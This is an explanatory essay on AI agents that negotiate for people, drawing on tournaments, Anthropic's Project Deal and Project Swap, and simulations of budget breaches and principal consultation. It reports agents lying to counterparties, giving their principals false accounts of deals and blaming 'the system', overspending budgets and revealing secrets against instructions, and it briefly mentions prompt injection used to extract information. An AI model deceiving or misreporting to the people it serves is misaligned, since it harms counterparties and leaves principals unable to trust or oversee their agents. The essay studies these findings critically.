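Vaccaro and colleagues separated the value an agent claims from the value both sides create. If the two players in Facebook's game score 10 and 6, they create 16 points and the first player claims 10. The researchers found that warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. In the transcripts, friendly language, thanks and questions were associated with reaching a deal. Long conversations, which were more typical of dominant agents, were associated with deadlock. Facebook's stubborn agent was also prone to deadlock.

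Telling an agent to be nice may not by itself get a principal better deals. The entrants chose their own prompts, so people who asked for warmth may also have written better instructions in other respects. The counterparties were also language models, which developers train to be agreeable, so they may respond to courtesy more readily than a purchasing manager would. Some entrants also tried to manipulate the other agent's instructions, a tactic that theories of human negotiation do not cover.

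### Does lying pay?

*Evolving Deception* (2026) measured lying among language models competing as bidders. The models deceived without being told to, at rates above 0.84. In single-round bidding, explicit permission to deceive raised GPT-5's "deception density", a measure of how often it lied, from 0.64 to 0.78, but win rates did not improve and stayed below 0.12. In another comparison, high-performing models won 80% of the time when their instructions did not mention deception. When the instructions allowed it, their deception density rose from 0.36 to 0.62 and their win rate fell to 66%.

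The paper concludes that controlled deception works better than lying as much as possible. There is good evidence that lying as much as possible works poorly, at least for these bidders. The benefit of controlled deception is harder to establish, because even the models without permission to lie lied a great deal, and only a comparison with bidders that didn't lie could show whether moderate lying helped. Changing the instructions may also affect more than honesty, because a model that takes permission to lie as a hint about strategy might neglect its price.

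The work's full title adds that deception wins when agents evolve, meaning when they revise their strategies over repeated contests. This is compatible with the results on permission, since an agent that can keep the lies that worked and drop the others has an advantage over one that has only been encouraged to lie more. Facebook's reinforcement learning worked in a similar way.

### Language models against MBA students

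*PieArena* (2026) is a harder test than Facebook's comparison with Mechanical Turk workers because it uses cases from a negotiation course and trained MBA students as the human players. The researchers screened 326 chat models and had the selected ones negotiate against each other. They collected more than 25,000 transcripts of language-model negotiations and 167 human sessions at a business school. Because models compete with each other, the test gets harder as they improve, unlike an exam with fixed answers.

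GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, matched or beat the students. The paper's title claims "MBA-Level" performance, while the team's post on the forum LessWrong, *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs*, claims that their agents "outperform trained Yale MBAs". The students were bargaining over a case with none of their own money at stake, and they were still learning, so the result is weaker evidence of how the agents would do against experienced negotiators who know their industry.

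The models also differed in deception, arithmetic and obedience to instructions, which a ranking by deals alone would not show. These differences matter to a principal because an agent that bargains well but miscalculates the contract total can lose more than it gained, and one that ignores an instruction may get a good price for something the principal didn't want.

*Counterparty Modeling Is Not Strategy* (2026) found that language models were good at inferring a counterparty's preferences but did not reliably use this knowledge to make better offers. This weakness seems hard to reconcile with models matching MBA students.

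The tasks may reward different skills. In a case with a lot of conversation, a model can gain from a firm opening offer or a well-chosen argument without finding the best trade. The tests also used different models, and GPT-5 may not share the weaknesses of the others. But the most likely explanation is that the tests measure success differently. *PieArena* compares agents with people, who also miss good trades, whereas a test of offers can compare them with the best offer available. An agent can beat a student by 5 points to 4 when a better deal would have given both of them 7. Scoring the *PieArena* deals against the best possible ones would show how much value the models missed.

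ANAC's supply-chain results fit this explanation. Agents in that competition could also win without a sophisticated model of the counterparty, because controlling costs and closing deals mattered more. Knowing the other side's preferences helps only if there is a deal that takes advantage of them and the agent can find it.

Researchers at Yale have since run 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models to see which does best and why. Newsroom America's December notice, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), names neither the models nor the winner.

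### A score is not a principal

Tournaments show relative strength well. They can also identify causes, because an organiser can rerun the same scenario and change only the pace of concession or one line of a prompt. But a ranking depends on the opponents and rules. ANAC's default agent came first of four in the March 2026 test and last of 40 by the end of the season. An entry named Ianos scored 1,698 in one practice tournament and 4,153 in the next, apparently with the same code.

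The larger limitation is that a tournament gives the agent its principal's wishes as a finished list of numbers. A real buyer may not know how much a later delivery date is worth, may change their mind after seeing an offer, or may forget to mention something important. Some newer contests include people. In the *GLEE Competition at IAB@NeurIPS 2026*, agents bargain live with people as well as with other agents. ANAC plans a 2027 league in which a person and an agent team up against a third party.

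Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes simulated sales in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have if the agents had been evenly matched. In one simulation, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent bargained the price down to $900 and bought it. A competition that scored agents on discounts would have credited this one with $100, although it spent $400 more than the buyer wanted.

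## Agents that bargain for real people

In December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them, an experiment described in the company's *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers became the agent's written instructions. Each person had a budget of $100, which they later received as a gift card, plus their sales and minus their purchases. For a week the agents posted listings and haggled in ordinary language on Slack, the company's messaging system. They could not consult the people they represented, even to approve a deal, an arrangement Anthropic does not recommend outside an experiment.

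The company ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants did not learn which until they had completed a survey. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already owned. The participants then met to exchange the goods.

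### The agent-quality gap

The agent-quality gap is the disadvantage people face when their agent runs on a weaker model than the other side's. In the mixed markets, people completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. This is a large difference, since the average participant in the real market took part in only about five deals, counting both purchases and sales.

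The stronger model also got better prices. Comparing sales of the same item across all four markets, Anthropic's researchers estimate that Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12 and the mean $20.05. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Both estimates are statistically significant but imprecise, since the published p-values imply that either effect could plausibly be under 50 cents or over $4. The researchers point out that they assigned the models at random but not the deals, so part of the price difference may reflect Opus finding keener buyers rather than haggling better.

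Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. But these averages could obscure complaints if one end of the scale meant unfair to the buyer and the other meant unfair to the seller, because ratings from buyers and sellers who felt cheated would cancel each other out.

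The survey also asked people to rank their four sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time. But the test was too small to detect any but a very strong preference, since a significant result required at least 20 of the 28 to choose Opus. The data are compatible with anywhere from 40% to nearly 80% of people preferring the Opus result, so they don't show whether people noticed the difference.

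The participants saw all four results side by side, an advantage that an ordinary principal lacks. Someone who sells a bike through an agent for $38 never finds out that another agent would have got $65.

Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on whether an item sold or on what a buyer paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews. When the researchers controlled for asking price, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant. This evidence is weaker than it may seem because people chose their own instructions, and a high asking price is itself a way of bargaining hard.

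Some of what the agents wrote was untrue. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an agent claimed it had been slow to get back in touch because it was busy moving into a new home, an excuse similar to those CICERO made to its allies. The researchers suspect that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. Nobody seems to have lost anything as a result, but the participants were colleagues who had volunteered, with small sums at stake and little reason to exploit each other. Strangers or companies might be less forgiving and more willing to exploit each other.

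### Swapping books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled sequel, in which employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away. After a chat of about five minutes, each person's agent went onto a trading floor to swap the book for one that person would enjoy. The participants also ranked ten books so the researchers could check how well the agents had understood their tastes.

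The agents' rankings matched their principals' on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an average agent ordered about 27 correctly, against 22 or 23 by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it may be, but it still allows many bad trades. If its errors are evenly spread, an agent that swaps its book for one it thinks its principal would prefer will be wrong about 39% of the time, and in those cases skilful bargaining makes it more likely to get the worse book. The harm is probably smaller than this suggests, since agents are most likely to confuse books that the principal likes about equally. Still, the researchers found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

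Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a report for the Swedish business site Realtid, writes that 201 people took part. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were also told to see that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from Haiku to Opus brought a gain six times as large. Some of the cooperative agents knowingly took a book lower on their list so that everyone would get one, according to *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网.

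The researchers reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. This is better evidence than Project Deal's because the researchers chose the instructions themselves. It still doesn't show that Opus is better at haggling, since a stronger model may make better use of the information it has about its principal. Anthropic also sells both models and charges more for Opus, so independent evidence would be useful.

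### Broken budgets

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, provide some of that evidence from simulations with no real buyers or sellers. They had nine models, including several from OpenAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, haggle over 50 real products such as electronics, vehicles and homes. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other. The researchers gave the seller an estimated wholesale cost and told it not to sell below that. They told the buyer not to exceed its budget, which ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. They counted a negotiation as a failure if it ran for 30 rounds without a decision.

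Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 6.3% and 5.8%. The stronger models mostly stayed under 3% on both measures, but better negotiators did not always keep to their budgets more reliably. OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator overall and overspent in 2.7% of cases, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini did so in only 0.4%. Buyers overspent only when their budget was below the retail price, which is when a real principal could least afford it.

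With large budgets, buyers instead tended to accept the first price that fell within the budget, although they were instructed to get the lowest price they could. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the least favourable budget level than at the most favourable one. Some buyers paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer revealed it, despite being told not to unless necessary. The seller then used that figure as the starting point for its demands.

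To estimate what a weaker agent costs, Zhu and colleagues compared 39 negotiations in which every pairing reached a deal. Against DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models, weaker buyers paid only 1% to 2% more than an evenly matched buyer, but weaker sellers took in 7% to 14% less than an evenly matched seller. These percentages are based on pooled dollar amounts, so expensive goods count for more. They also measure sale price rather than profit, so if a seller's costs stay the same, its profit falls by a larger percentage than these figures show.

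The models in this study are old, and a newer one might stay within its budget every time. But people can be harder to deal with than another model. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked an AI agent in their newsroom into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

### Keeping the principal involved

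One remedy would be for the agent to consult its principal during the negotiation. Pan and colleagues tested this in 11,200 simulated negotiations, comparing agents that had a principal to consult with agents that did not. An agent with a principal, played by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, had to learn the principal's preferences by asking. It could ask more questions at any point and needed the principal's consent to close the deal. The principal could not see the two agents' messages to each other.

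Agents with a principal present earned 13.7% more on average. About half of this gain remained when the principal took part only in an opening conversation, and all of it disappeared when the principal answered only with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". The gains were largest in simple contests over a price or a sum of money, and were not significant in Deal or No Deal or a similar multi-issue game about camping supplies. Only one side had a principal present, so much of the advantage in the price games might cancel out if both sides had one.

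The researchers also had a model check the transcripts for misconduct. Misconduct toward the principal included false reports about the negotiation, claims of actions the agent hadn't taken, and invented urgency. Misconduct toward the counterparty included false statements about the state of the negotiation, invented urgency, and offers of things that weren't up for negotiation. The table shows the results for four of the eight models.

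| Model | Change in payout with principal present | Misconduct toward principal | Misconduct toward counterparty, principal absent | Misconduct toward counterparty, principal present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +19.0% | 50.0% | 3.4% | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +1.7% | 16.3% | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +16.7% | 5.1% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +9.6% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
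| Average of all eight | +13.7% | 14.3% | 2.6% | 5.5% |

The 14.3% means that a principal who approves a deal may be relying on a false account from the agent. In one run, an agent urged its principal to accept because the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so. In another, an agent told its principal that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". The figure does not mean that a principal's presence makes an agent less loyal, since an agent working alone has nobody to mislead.

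Haiku 4.5, the weaker model in Project Deal, gave by far the least accurate accounts of its deals. Someone who uses a cheap agent may therefore get both a worse deal and a less accurate account of it.

### Supplier contracts

Large companies already use negotiation agents, mostly for contracts too small to be worth a buyer's time. The best-documented case is Walmart, which tried a chatbot from Pactum on 89 suppliers of goods and services for its own use, such as store equipment. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that the chatbot reached deals with 64% of them, against a target of 20%, and took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% and got more time to pay. When it extended the system to other countries, the chatbot reached deals with 68% of suppliers and saved an average of 3%.

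These figures come from Walmart, whose staff helped write the article, and there was no comparison group. Walmart had not been negotiating with many of its smaller suppliers, so the results suggest that an agent does better than a standard contract, but they don't show that it does better than a human buyer. The figures also leave out the effect on suppliers, who wait longer for their money when Walmart gets more time to pay. Other large buyers, including the shipping company Maersk, have used Pactum's agents, but most of the savings figures come from Pactum itself.

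Walmart's suppliers knew they were dealing with a machine, unlike the people who played against CICERO, and most still reached a deal. The chatbot worked within terms that Walmart had set in advance, so its job was much narrower than finding someone a snowboard.

### Limits, approval and liability

The surest protection against overspending is a limit that the agent cannot override, such as an account that refuses payments above a set amount. The buyers that Zhu and colleagues tested had only a written instruction. A $500 cap would have stopped the agent in Stanford HAI's example from buying a $900 iPhone, but it would not stop a bad deal for $499. Agents also bargain less when they have more to spend, so users should probably set the cap near the price they hope to pay rather than the most they can afford.

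Anthropic has considered having users sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow, according to a Financial Times report cited by Colliander. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment. A signed document would help settle later disputes about what the agent was allowed to do. It would not by itself keep the agent within those limits, since the agents that broke their budgets also had clear instructions.

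The company is also weighing how often an agent should check in. The gains that Pan and colleagues measured are evidence that checking in can help, but the false reports show that the principal needs to see the actual offer, not just the agent's summary. Reviewing offers takes time, which people hope to save by using an agent. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, treat this as the basic trade-off for users, who accept somewhat worse decisions in return for less effort.

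Private information is harder to protect, because the agent needs some of it to bargain. The buyers who revealed their budgets showed that telling an agent to keep a secret is not enough. Some counterparties will also try to extract private information. In the MIT competition, one agent attempted this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a message in the hope that the other agent will obey them. Anthropic reportedly wants its agents to be wary of such tricks without becoming "paranoid". A more dependable safeguard would be to give the agent only the information it needs. For example, a buyer's agent could start with a target price and ask the buyer for permission to go higher only if necessary.

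Anthropic looks to the rules for human intermediaries as a model for dealing with losses that the principal never notices. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients and pass a licensing exam. According to Colliander, the company's researchers suggest that agents may need a similar certificate, plus a test of whether they have understood their client. Project Swap shows that such a test is possible, since ranking ten books was enough to reveal how little the agents knew. It is still unclear whether certified agents would get people better deals.

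Certified agents would still differ in skill. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the study of the MIT competition, told the Financial Times that agents could give bargaining skill to people who could never afford a representative, but that inequality will grow if the best agents go mainly to those with the most resources. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) share this worry in *Virtual Agent Economies* and propose auctions as a fairer way to allocate resources among agents. Some auctions make haggling pointless, because if the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. An agent would still need to know what the item is worth to its user, which it may not learn from a five-minute chat.

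An agent can also harm the people it bargains with. According to the Financial Times report, Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. The American Bar Association's rules give one possible answer. They forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to the other side, but do not ordinarily count a claim about the lowest settlement a client would accept as one. By this standard, an agent could call a flexible price "non-negotiable", but it probably could not invent a rival buyer. A stricter rule might reduce principals' payouts very little. In the negotiations that Pan and colleagues ran, misconduct and presenting a wish as a fixed limit both had almost no correlation with payout.

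Some existing law applies to agents that make deals on people's behalf, so Anthropic slightly overstated the gap when it wrote in April 2026 that the legal frameworks for them "simply don't exist yet". Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a binding contract even if no person has reviewed its terms, so a principal may be bound by a bad deal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It is less clear whether a principal can recover the loss from the developer when an agent exceeds its budget, or how far a principal is liable for a lie that they neither ordered nor knew about.
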